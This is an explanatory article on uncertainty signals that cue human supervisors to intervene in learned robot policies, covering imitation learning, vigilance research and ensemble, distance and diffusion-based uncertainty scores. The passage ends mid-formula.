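# Uncertainty displays for supervisors of learned robot policies: when to cue an intervention

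## Learned policies, supervisors and three ways to decide on an intervention

An uncertainty display is a signal, such as a bar on a screen or a tone of varying pitch, that shows a person how unsure a robot's control software is about its next action. The software is a *learned policy*, a function fitted to data that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. No programmer wrote the policy's rules, so no one can read them to find out in advance where it will fail. A common safeguard is a *supervisor*, a person who watches the robot and can take control of it. An *intervention* is a period in which the supervisor controls or corrects the robot, and a *cue* is any signal from the system that suggests the supervisor should consider intervening. A cue may be a continuous display, which shows the level of uncertainty at all times, or an alert, which occurs only when a score crosses a threshold.

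For example, a robot arm at an assembly bench might pick a steel pin from a tray and insert it into a hole in a metal housing. Most insertions succeed, but occasionally the gripper holds the pin at a slight tilt, the pin catches on the rim, and the arm keeps pushing until something bends. The supervisor can steer the arm with a hand controller.

### Learning from demonstrations, and why small errors grow

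The usual way to obtain such a policy is imitation learning. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) defines it broadly as machine-learning methods that use a teacher's input to train a system that makes decisions in sequence. In its simplest version, behavioural cloning, a person steers the arm through the insertion dozens of times while software records the sensor readings and the person's actions. A training procedure then adjusts the policy until its outputs match the recorded actions. Image classifiers learn in much the same way, but a classifier's answer for one photograph has no influence on the next photograph, whereas the arm's movement at one moment determines what its camera shows at the next.

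Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), building on earlier work by two of them, show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how much this difference can increase a policy's mistakes. Suppose the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If errors had no after-effects, a run would contain about Tε mistakes. But a single mistake may carry the robot into a state that no demonstration contains, where the policy has nothing to imitate, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong as well. A mistake can begin at any of T steps and spoil up to T steps, which gives an upper limit of T²ε. For an insertion of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the average is about 0.2 mistakes per run if errors have no after-effects, and up to 40 if they do.

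Later theory makes the outlook for robot arms somewhat worse. In its account of the field, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding error as fairly mild where states and actions are discrete, as in a board game. But an arm moves by continuous amounts, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable. The same paper offers preliminary evidence that more complex policies may escape this growth, and it finds that demonstrations with good coverage avoid it. These results identify a risk, but they don't predict how often a given arm will jam a pin.

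More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track it could fall off. Extra laps by the human expert brought no improvement because they were all alike and showed no recoveries. In a second game, the learned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them. The same problem occurs at the bench, where a skilled demonstrator seldom jams a pin, so the recordings do not show how to free one.

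Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states that the robot itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it leads to, including the bad ones.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

With one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Ross and colleagues also showed that, under certain assumptions, the extra cost now grows as uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states the policy itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This factor u is small for a tilt in mid-air, which a competent person corrects in a second, and large for a pin already wedged in its hole.

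In the simple version of DAgger, a human expert names the right action while the policy keeps steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people's corrections get worse when they cannot feel the effect of their own steering, so their variant gives a human driver full control for as long as the correction lasts.

### What an intervention is for

An intervention of this sort can prevent an imminent failure, and it can supply a training example from a state in which the policy needs help. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, distinguishes these two purposes. A supervisor who straightens a tilted pin may serve both at once. The experiments in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) show how interventions on a real robot arm can be used for training. While the person steers, the original policy keeps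 computing actions, but they are not sent to the motors. Software records the difference between the human's action and the policy's at each step, and an additional policy learns from those differences.

Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, tested how much recordings of operator takeovers improve a policy. They used 20 demonstrations to train a robot to scoop rice, then had an operator take over whenever the policy drifted towards failure. A policy trained on those demonstrations plus 20 takeovers moved 35.4 grams of rice in 45 seconds, compared with 19.8 grams for a policy trained on 40 ordinary demonstrations. With 60 recordings in each training set, the policies moved 49.2 and 41.0 grams, although the set with takeovers contained little more than half as much recorded time. Each figure is an average of ten trials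 that varied widely, so the smaller difference is less certain. Policies trained with takeovers also mostly did better on two other tasks, putting a pen in a box and folding trousers.

But human corrections are noisy data. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a simulated study in which eight people with experience of steering robots supervised three manipulation tasks. The human's action had a higher long-run value than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the case.

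A cue timed for one purpose can also come at the wrong moment for the other. To save the pin, the supervisor should step in while there is still room to correct the tilt. For training, stepping in after the pin has begun to catch may be more useful, because the demonstrations don't include that state.

### Who decides

In a *human-gated* arrangement, the supervisor alone decides when control changes hands. The person at the bench watches every insertion, sees the pin tilt, presses the trigger on the hand controller, straightens the pin and lets go. The operator in the rice experiment worked this way. The job demands unbroken attention, and *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that the supervisor also has to predict what the robot will do next. If the pin jams, the failure to act is the supervisor's, because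 nothing else in the system checks for trouble. But an employer who has one person watch a bench all day shares the blame when that person misses something anyone would have missed. Kelly and colleagues say their method relies on the human expert for safety during training and is unsuitable wherever people cannot quickly recognise danger and react.

In *robot-gated* control, the system decides when the supervisor should intervene. Software computes a score at every step of the insertion. When the score passes the threshold, the arm stops and the supervisor, who may have been doing other work, takes over. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) built such a system in *ThriftyDAgger* for a simulated task close to the one at the bench, threading a ring over a peg. The supervisor no longer has to watch, but must be available and quickly understand what has gone wrong in an insertion they did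 not see begin.

In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) tested the idea on a simulated navigation robot. Its success rate rose from 52 to 91 per cent when a path planner, standing in for the human expert, supplied 30 per cent of the actions. With a real person supplying 23 per cent of the actions, in a simulated building that was new to the policy, success rose from below 10 to above 90 per cent. Help at the moments the software chose clearly improved the success rate, but both comparisons were with an unaided robot, so they cannot establish whether a person watching the robot would have chosen better moments.

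Under robot-gated control, whoever designed the score and set the threshold is mainly responsible for a missed failure, since the supervisor was not told to watch. *REALM* (2025) shows how much a supervisor can depend on the robot's signals. In its user study, coloured lights near the gripper of a robot running a learned policy showed participants what help it required, and white meant none. The design did not include takeovers on the person's own initiative for cases where the robot is mistakenly confident, but left them to possible future versions.

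In a *cued* arrangement, the system signals and the supervisor decides whether to intervene. At the bench, a tone sounds while the arm keeps moving; the supervisor looks up, judges the angle of the pin, and either takes over or lets the insertion run. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, studied this arrangement with twenty people who supervised a walking robot as it explored an outdoor site. After an alert, participants decided whether the robot needed a new waypoint while also checking photographs of detected objects. The robot navigated using mapping and planning software, not a policy learned from demonstrations, so the study applies to the bench example only by analogy.

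With cueing, a supervisor must judge both whether an alert calls for action and how far to trust the absence of one. This makes responsibility harder to assign. A supervisor who hears the tone, looks, and wrongly lets the arm continue has made the error. If an intervention was needed and no tone sounded, the detector failed, but the supervisor could still have acted. An organisation that introduces cues should therefore decide beforehand whether supervisors must keep watching when there is no alert.

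Most published work concerns human-gated or robot-gated control. *Early Failure Detection* names only these two strategies for passing control to a person, and both *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) and Wan and colleagues sort earlier methods into the same two groups. Cued supervision of learned policies has the least direct evidence of the three arrangements. Moletta and colleagues computed a score for how far the robot had strayed from its training data, but they computed it afterwards from recordings and only proposed it as support for the operator's decision. Much of what researchers know about how people respond to cues comes from driving, aviation and mobile robots.

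### Two kinds of uncertainty

The score behind a cue is often an estimate of *predictive uncertainty*, which is how uncertain the policy's prediction of the right action is in the current state. A policy can run without this estimate, which generally takes some extra calculation. It still outputs a movement when given an image unlike anything in the demonstrations, and that movement may look normal.

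*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, for example when every demonstration used grey steel pins but today's tray holds brass ones. A standard way to detect such a gap is to train several versions of the policy and compare their outputs, which tend to agree where data are plentiful but may diverge where data are sparse. Kelly and colleagues call this spread "doubt" and expect it to be high in regions that the training data represent poorly. Suitable new demonstrations, here with brass pins, reduce epistemic uncertainty.

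*Aleatoric* uncertainty remains no matter how many demonstrations of the same kind one collects. It can arise because several actions are acceptable, as when the arm can approach the hole from the left or the right and the demonstrators did both. It can also arise from noisy observations, as when glare hides the rim of the hole and the same image fits several true positions.

Unfamiliar pins are a good reason for a supervisor to look up, but a free choice between two good approaches is not, and an alert about it would only interrupt. Glare is an intermediate case, since more data of the same kind would not help the policy but a person with a better view might. Hoque and colleagues make the related point that disagreement between human and robot actions is harmless while a gripper crosses open space but serious when it closes on an object.

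Uncertainty can also be low where risk is high. Pins jam in the last few millimetres of the insertion, but the policy's versions may agree closely there because every demonstration covers that part.

### Four outcomes of an alert

An alert either sounds or does not, and an intervention is either needed or not. The combinations have standard names.

| | Intervention needed | No intervention needed |
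|---|---|---|
| **Alert given** | Hit: the tone sounds and the pin would otherwise have jammed | False alarm: the tone sounds, but the pin would have gone in |
| **No alert** | Miss: the pin jams and no tone sounded | Correct silence: the pin goes in and no tone sounds |

An alert in the top left cell can still come too late. If the tone sounds after the pin has wedged, it is no more useful than a miss. The *lead time*, from the alert to the last moment when the failure can be prevented, has to be long enough for a person to look, decide and act. A continuous display fits the table only once someone decides how high the bar must be to call for action.

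The table also applies to robot-gated control, with a handover in place of the tone, but the errors have different consequences. A false alarm makes a cued supervisor glance at the arm unnecessarily. In a robot-gated system, it stops the arm, and the supervisor must pick up the controller, check for a problem and hand control back. After a miss, a cued supervisor may still notice the tilt, while a robot-gated supervisor is probably busy elsewhere. These differences are the main argument for cueing, but the advantage after a miss holds only if cued supervisors keep watching.

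The table is hard to fill in because once the supervisor steps in, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues randomly selected 40 robot states and replayed each one twice from closely matched conditions, once with human intervention and once without. Intervention increased the explored area by an average of 7.7 square metres (95 per cent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This shows a benefit across the whole set, but not which individual interventions were needed. At a physical bench, someone has to judge from recordings whether the pin would have jammed, or let some insertions continue after an alert, using inexpensive parts.

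## What a supervisor must do without a cue

To save a tilted pin without a cue, a supervisor at the assembly bench must keep watching the arm, predict what the policy will do next, judge whether that will cause damage, decide to step in, take hold of the controller, and steer the pin straight. If any of these steps goes wrong, the pin may bend. Psychologists have studied the first step since the 1940s. Evidence on the others comes from process plants, simulated robots and a few small studies of people who supervise robots remotely.

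### Keeping watch

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. For two hours, observers watched a pointer like the hand of a clock move in regular steps, and had to report the rare occasions when it made a double jump. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then declined more gradually. Psychologists call this loss the *vigilance decrement*. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

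Detection seems to decline over time merely because people have to look for an infrequent signal without a break, and it gets worse as signals become rarer. A supervisor is therefore more likely to miss a failure when the robot rarely fails. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces the classic curves, which come from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. A robot arm that makes two insertions a minute and jams one pin in 200 fails only about once every 100 minutes, and retraining that halves its error rate would extend that interval to 200 minutes.

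An employer cannot simply use the half-hour figure as a limit on shifts, though. A moving arm gives a person more to look at than a pointer does, and experiments with richer displays have had mixed results. The National Academies chapter describes one in which people watched three displays at once and missed signals increasingly often from the first signal onward. In others, with 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, but people missed signals throughout.

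Researchers also disagree about what declines. An observer may become less able to tell a signal from its background (a loss of sensitivity), may demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or may stop attending for a while. Hemmerich and colleagues note that recent studies separating these causes provide robust evidence only for the demand for stronger evidence and the lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate agree that some apparent losses of sensitivity are statistical artefacts that arise when false alarms are already close to zero, but they think ruling out such losses entirely is unwarranted.

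At the bench, a supervisor whose attention lapses doesn't notice the pin tilt, while one who has adopted a stricter standard sees the tilt but lets it pass because pins almost always go in. Klein and Feltmate describe one explanation for the stricter standard, which is that people begin by overestimating how often signals occur and report fewer as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. On that account, a supervisor may grow slower to react to a reliable arm because they have learned how rarely it fails, not because they are lazy. Mackworth found that urging people to pay attention had no effect, but a half-hour break, an interrupting telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline.

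*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people struggle to supervise automated plants. Designers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person can, then leave a person to watch for the machine's rare failures. But nobody can attend effectively for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens, so the plant needs an automatic alarm. Someone must then notice when the alarm stops working, and operators do not monitor equipment well after it has run acceptably for a long time. Keeping a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The argument implies that people are worst at monitoring the systems that fail least, and it also applies to supervisors who rely on a cue.

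Remote robot operators often have to watch several video feeds. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the eyes of 12 untrained people who each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two mobile robots with arms, with three camera views per robot. Fine movements of the arm and gripper attracted a larger share of the glances from one robot to the other than their share of the viewing time would predict, while driving and standing idle attracted a smaller share. When participants later reviewed their own gaze, some noticed that they tended to disengage once a scene became predictable. One said they were bored when a robot got stuck and looked at it with interest again only when it seemed to have found a new object.

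A supervisor watching two robots could look away from a stuck one when it needs help. The evidence for this is indirect, because participants watched recordings and could not intervene. They also had to talk aloud, which was meant to keep them engaged and may have changed where they looked. A silent supervisor on a long shift might lose interest sooner.

### Predicting and judging

The supervisor also has to anticipate the arm's movements from little information. In *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots from interventions, the person decides whether to take over by predicting whether the robot will fail, without seeing what action it will take in the current state.

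An operator of conventional automation can compare its behavior against a standard. In Bainbridge's example of a batch process, each variable should follow a known course, which the operator can learn from training or a special display. A learned policy may have no single correct course, since two good insertions can take different paths to the hole. The supervisor therefore tends to rely on human experience of what is easy and hard, which may not fit the policy.

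A task that looks easy to a supervisor can be one the policy usually fails. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, a learned policy moved pieces of chicken muscle into a desired shape in all 20 trials that resembled its training. It succeeded only once in 15 further trials, which each involved a poor grip point, an unfamiliar tissue shape, or a goal that required two movements in sequence, such as lifting an edge and then folding it over. The researchers chose these cases because they lay outside the training data, so the result is not a failure rate for surgery. But a person who can lift an edge of tissue can usually fold it over too, and a supervisor who had watched the 20 successes would have little reason to expect the failures. Similarly, brass pins at the bench may look no harder to handle than steel ones, even if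 the policy has never handled brass.

Supervisors may also disagree with a policy that is doing well. The simulated study in *Q-OIL* found that people's corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, for example grasping an object from the left when the robot learned to grasp it from the right. A supervisor who expects a grasp from the left may think the robot is starting to make a mistake when it approaches from the right.

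When prediction is difficult, people can wait for visible trouble, and the same study suggests that they do. It used a reference model to estimate how close each state was to success. When supervisors took over, the robot's current action was about as good, compared with the best available one, as it was at other times, but progress had recently levelled off or reversed. This is partly because participants were instructed to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. A rule based on stalled progress predicted takeovers only roughly. In held-out test data, it flagged 61 per cent of the interventions, but fewer than one in five of the moments it flagged were interventions.

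A stall is a late sign of a tilted pin, because the arm moves normally towards the housing and stops only once the pin has caught on the rim. Bainbridge describes a similar problem in process plants, where a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Similarly, an arm that keeps making small corrections to a slipping grip could look healthy. A supervisor who relies on visible trouble will therefore tend to miss the period when correction is easiest.

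### Intervening too late or too soon

A supervisor can intervene too late or when the robot would have recovered by itself. If the intervention is too late, the pin has already wedged, which damages the part, stops the bench and may damage the gripper. The harm from a needless intervention is harder to see. The supervisor wastes time and effort, may perform the movement worse than the robot would have, and never learns that the policy could have handled the situation. If interventions are used for training, the needless correction also enters the training data.

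*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2026) examines how experience affects this choice. Twenty-seven people, classed as novice (11), intermediate (11) or experienced (5), supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel system, by placing a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The robot's behaviour before the intervention was a recording, so everyone saw the same events. The researchers timed each intervention from when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds at a planned trouble spot, and afterwards ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered.

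Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced supervisors, and their timing varied less. They responded to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. More experienced supervisors gave the robot time to free itself. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time, and one experienced participant thought afterwards that waiting even longer would have been better. The robot covered more with experienced or intermediate supervisors than it did alone, but novices made no statistically significant difference.

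In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better without help. It met no serious difficulty until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

These results are limited by having only five experienced people and by the artificial rule of one intervention per run. The statistical analysis seems to treat each person's four runs as coming from four different people, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The paper also does not describe the robot's navigation software as a learned policy.

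The experts' patience also suited the task. A tracked robot that hesitates in a tunnel loses a few seconds and may well find its way out, so waiting does little harm. When a robot presses a pin against a rim, the problem gets worse with every moment, and a novice's early intervention could be better. Supervisors therefore need to know which kinds of trouble the robot can get out of by itself. The experienced participants had used this simulator for one to five years, but the supervisor of a learned policy may have to relearn how it behaves each time engineers retrain it.

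### Taking the controls and acting

After deciding to intervene, the supervisor has to take over a movement that the policy began. A person who has left the work to automation lacks the current picture of the situation, and in time the practised skill, needed to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Bainbridge draws on plant practice and earlier studies of operators to explain why it arises. Most measurements of takeover time come from driving.

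She begins with the predictions and decisions about a process that people keep in mind when they control it by hand, which take time to build up. Plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry acts on minimal information. A supervisor who has watched the arm closely is better prepared than one called from another room, but still has not felt the pin through the controller.

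Physical skills also deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may perform like a beginner. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot the target in both directions. Clumsy corrections also make it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from the operator. And since people usually take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill then than in ordinary operation.

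*Q-OIL* scored people's control of robot arms by estimating how many steps remained to the goal after a person's action and dividing this by the number that would remain after the best action in the same state. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrective actions 3.16. In 30 per cent of interventions, the robot ended further from success than when the person took over. The participants were familiar with steering robots remotely, and the controls were simpler than those of a full arm, so inexperience is unlikely to fully explain these results. Corrections may score worse partly because they start wherever the policy got into difficulty, while demonstrations start from a comfortable position chosen by the person or set by the task.

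### What a workload score leaves out

Studies of supervisors often measure how demanding the job feels with the *NASA Task Load Index* (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. In the original version, the person also compares these six factors in pairs to show which mattered most, and the answers set the weights for an overall score. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average of the ratings.

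The score is useful for comparing two ways of doing the same job, but it records only an impression formed afterward. A session with nineteen quiet minutes and ten frantic seconds gets a single set of ratings, which cannot show when the load was high. A low score may mean that a display made supervision easier or that the supervisor stopped watching.

People's ratings of their own performance also cannot replace a measurement of it. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, which used its own questions instead of the NASA-TLX, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants at 6.8 and intermediate ones at 4.2. Only 19 people answered, but the novices were as confident as the experienced participants even though the novices' interventions achieved less. An evaluation of a cue should therefore pair workload ratings with a record of which failures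 supervisors noticed, when they intervened and what happened next.

### What a cue could take over

A cue helps most by relieving supervisors of constant watching. A tone can reach a supervisor who is looking at a second robot or whose mind has wandered. It might also help after long quiet periods, when supervisors require stronger evidence of a problem before they act, because a reliable alert gives them good reason to take a slight tilt seriously.

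A cue can give the supervisor some help with prediction. Software can examine the policy's intended action before the arm moves, which the supervisor cannot do by eye. A measure of uncertainty then indicates that the policy may be in difficulty, though it doesn't show where the pin will end up. In the tunnel study, most participants said they would rather the robot asked for help than spot the need themselves, and novices felt this most strongly. This preference doesn't show that alerts improve supervision. Testing that requires a comparison with people who receive no alerts, such as the one in the outdoor study of a walking robot by Jiang, Paris and colleagues.

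The supervisor still has to judge whether this tilt will jam the pin and whether the robot is likely to recover, and then has to move the pin by hand. A cue may weaken these abilities if it lets people watch less and steer less often. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible. At the bench, the supervisor could easily practice by inserting a few pins with the hand controller each day, including some that start at a tilt.

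## Computing a signal of uncertainty from the policy

A learned policy does not normally output its own uncertainty, so software has to compute the score that determines when to cue the supervisor. It can base this score on the disagreement among several versions of the policy, how unfamiliar the current observation is, how the policy generates its action, or the visible progress of the task.

Many monitors add up the scores over a run. Most of the methods compared in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compute a score each time the policy chooses an action, add it to the earlier scores from that run, and report a failure when the sum passes a threshold. Summing reduces the effect of brief spikes. But it suits an alert better than a continuous display, because a sum of positive scores never falls, so a bar showing it would stay high after the robot had recovered.

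### Disagreement among several policies

The most widely used score comes from an *ensemble*, a set of networks that all learn the same task. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Train several networks on the demonstrations, each from different random starting values. Some methods also give each network a different sample of the data.
2. At every step of the task, feed the current observation to all of them and collect their actions.
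3. For each dimension of the action, calculate the mean and the variance across the networks.
4. Combine the variances into one number, for example by averaging them.

If K networks output actions a₁ to a_K, the mean action is ā = (1/K) Σ aₖ and the variance is σ² = (1/K) Σ (aₖ − ā)². *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) uses the standard deviation, σ, as the score.

Suppose five networks output the arm's next movement at the assembly bench, in millimetres right and down. The table gives invented outputs for three situations: a steel pin like those in the demonstrations, a brass pin unlike any of them, and a steel pin with a clamp in the way, which the demonstrators passed sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

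| | Steel pin | Brass pin | Clamp in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (1.0, 2.0) | (1, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Network 2 | (1.1, 1.9) | (3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| Network 3 | (0.9, 2.1) | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Network 4 | (1.0, 2.0) | (0, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Network 5 | (1.0, 2.0) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Mean | (1.0, 2.0) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Variance | (0.004, 0.004) | (2.0, 0.8) | (6.0, 0) |
| Score (average variance) | 0.004 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

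For the brass pin, the sideways outputs are 1, 3, −1, 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. Their squared distances from the mean are 0, 4, 4, 1 and 1, which average 2.0. The same calculation for the downward outputs gives 0.8. The score is the average of these two results, 1.4, which is 350 times the score for the steel pin and high enough that a supervisor would want to be alerted.

But the clamp produces an even higher score, although every network has a sound plan. The mean action is also dangerous here because it sends the pin straight down into the clamp.

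A robot's action may combine distances in millimetres, angles in degrees and the opening of a gripper. The software should rescale each dimension to a common range before averaging the variances, because otherwise the dimension with the largest numbers would dominate the average.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) explain in *EnsembleDAgger* why disagreement might indicate danger as well as unfamiliarity. Experts tend to avoid failure, so a state that differs from their demonstrations is probably closer to failure. This reasoning applies better to a car drifting towards the edge of a road than to the bench, where every good insertion passes within a fraction of a millimetre of a jam.

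Menda and colleagues' system let the policy act only if the variance among its networks' actions was low and their mean action was close to the expert's. A cue can't use the second test while the supervisor is only watching, because there is no human action to compare. However, they report that the variance test alone trained a better policy than the comparison with the expert alone, with the same loss of safety. They tested their method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running figure.

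Menda and colleagues also assume that the expert has mainly one way of acting. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) examined a case where this is false, a simple navigation task with two good routes around a circle. An ensemble disagreed strongly at the point where the routes divide, even though the training data covered that point well.

Lee and colleagues then trained policies to push a T-shaped block, using demonstrations from either one simulated expert or two who preferred to rotate it in opposite directions. With one expert, a five-policy ensemble requested help in every run that would have failed, but also in 89 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. With two, it requested help in only 29 per cent of failing runs and 10 per cent of successful ones. They attribute the misses to the two experts' diverging plans, which raise the variance in the training data. The software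 sets its threshold from that data, so an unfamiliar state no longer stands out. Depending on how the threshold is set, an ensemble can therefore produce false alarms when the policy faces a harmless choice, or miss a failure elsewhere.

Five networks take about five times as much computation as one, both in training and at run time. Kobayashi adds that nobody can predict how far apart the networks' outputs will be, even after rescaling, which makes a threshold hard to choose. To address this, he constrains training to try to keep each network's error on the expert's actions within the chosen limit.

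*Monte Carlo dropout* is an alternative that takes less compute to train. It runs one network several times on the same observation, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and measures the variance of the outputs. *VR-DAgger* (2026) rescales the dimensions of the action and averages the variance over them to get a score. The system computes this score after a run has failed and uses its three highest peaks to select short clips for a person to correct. This doesn't show that the score would rise early enough to serve as a live cue.

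### Distance from the training data

Several networks can agree on an action for an image that none of them has seen before. Another approach ignores the action and measures how unusual the observation is. The policy already converts its camera images and the robot's position into a list of numbers, called *features*. Software can record the features of every training observation, calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, and then compute the *Mahalanobis distance* of the current features x:

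d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A value 3 units from the mean gives d = 3 if the feature's standard deviation is 1, and d = 0.3 if it is 10.

The formula also detects unusual combinations of values. If the hole always looked larger as the gripper descended during the demonstrations, a low gripper with a small-looking hole would give a large distance, even if each value was common on its own.

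Moletta and colleagues calculated this distance for their rice-scooping robot from 1,056 features, 512 for each of two images and 16 for each of two robot poses. They estimated the mean and covariance with a method that limits the influence of outliers. If the features follow a normal distribution, a typical training observation lies about √1,056, or 32, from the mean, which gives a rough scale for their results.

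In one trial, the weakest policy, which had learned from 20 demonstrations, began with the highest distance and peaked at about 160 after roughly 25 seconds, when the spoon had moved outside the target bowl. The robot remained stuck for the rest of the trial. Two stronger policies started near 40 and stayed far lower than the weakest one for most of the trial. Both also peaked near the end, probably because the camera shook when the robot stopped abruptly.

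The distance therefore rose during a real failure but also for a harmless reason. Because the peak coincided with the failure, it is unclear how much warning a supervisor would have had. The two stronger policies had similar distances even though one moved more rice, so a supervisor can learn little from the distance about how well a competent policy is working. Each policy also has its own features, so comparisons between policies are inexact and engineers must recalculate μ and Σ after every retraining.

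The method adds little computation at run time, because the policy has to compute the features anyway. Its main weakness is that an unfamiliar observation is not necessarily a difficult one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) argue that an unfamiliar observation does not by itself reliably indicate failure in modern generalist policies, which learn from large datasets covering many tasks. Such a policy might work well despite a new tablecloth but still jam a familiar type of pin.

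### Signals from denoising

Many recent robots, including the rice scooper, use a *diffusion policy*, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. During training, software takes an action from a demonstration, adds a known amount of random noise, and adjusts the network until it can predict that noise from the noisy action and the robot's observation. To choose an action, the network starts with pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it until a usable movement remains. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, so a single network can learn to pass the clamp on either side.

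#### The denoising loss

Lee and colleagues turn the training error of such a policy into a score. Their method, Diff-DAgger, works as follows:

1. Let the policy generate an action for the current observation.
2. Add fresh random noise to that action, at many different strengths.
3. Have the network make its usual prediction from each noisy version.
4. Average the squared errors of these predictions.

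In symbols, the score for observation o and action a is the average of

‖y − f(o, √αₜ · a + √(1 − αₜ) · ε, t)‖²

over random noise ε and noise levels t. Here f is the network, y is the correct prediction, and αₜ determines how much of the original action remains. Lee and colleagues average 512 samples at each step. They compare the result with the same quantity computed on the training data, and in most tasks they call the expert when it exceeds the 99th percentile for two steps in a row.

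At the clamp, this score should be low for a movement to either side, because the network has learned both. It rises when the combination of observation and action is unlike the training data. In the pushing task with two experts, Diff-DAgger requested help in all the failing runs, compared with 29 per cent for the ensemble, but it also requested help in 48 per cent of the successful runs. With one expert, it requested help in 83 per cent of the failing runs and 8 per cent of the successful ones.

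In a third simulated task, which resembles the pin insertion, the robot plugged a charger into a socket. Diff-DAgger requested help in 68 per cent of failing runs and 18 per cent of successful ones. The ensemble's results for this task are hard to use because its reported overall accuracy of 37 per cent is outside the range allowed by its rates of 22 per cent on failing runs and 27 per cent on successful ones.

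In one run that Lee and colleagues illustrate, the charger began to slip and Diff-DAgger called the expert at 9.1 seconds. ThriftyDAgger, which combines an ensemble's measure of novelty with an estimate of risk, called at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger. The ensemble alone never called, and the run timed out at 25 seconds. For a supervisor, the 5.6 seconds between the two calls could mean steadying a loose grip instead of retrieving a part from the floor, but a single run can't show how often Diff-DAgger gives such an advantage.

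Diff-DAgger needs only one policy, rather than an ensemble. In the pushing task, it took about a quarter as long as the ensemble at each step and a fifth as long to train.

#### The directions of denoising

*Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) uses the denoising network differently. Its method applies to policies whose actions specify a *pose* (a position and orientation) for the gripper to reach. For each observation, the software samples many poses near the gripper's current one and treats each as if it were an almost finished action. The network's prediction for each sample gives an arrow showing where the policy would move that pose.

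If the policy has one clear target, the arrows converge on it. If it has two, they may form two groups that point in different directions. The software fits a *Gaussian mixture*, a model that describes the arrows as a small number of clusters, or *modes*. It then computes

uncertainty = D + α · V

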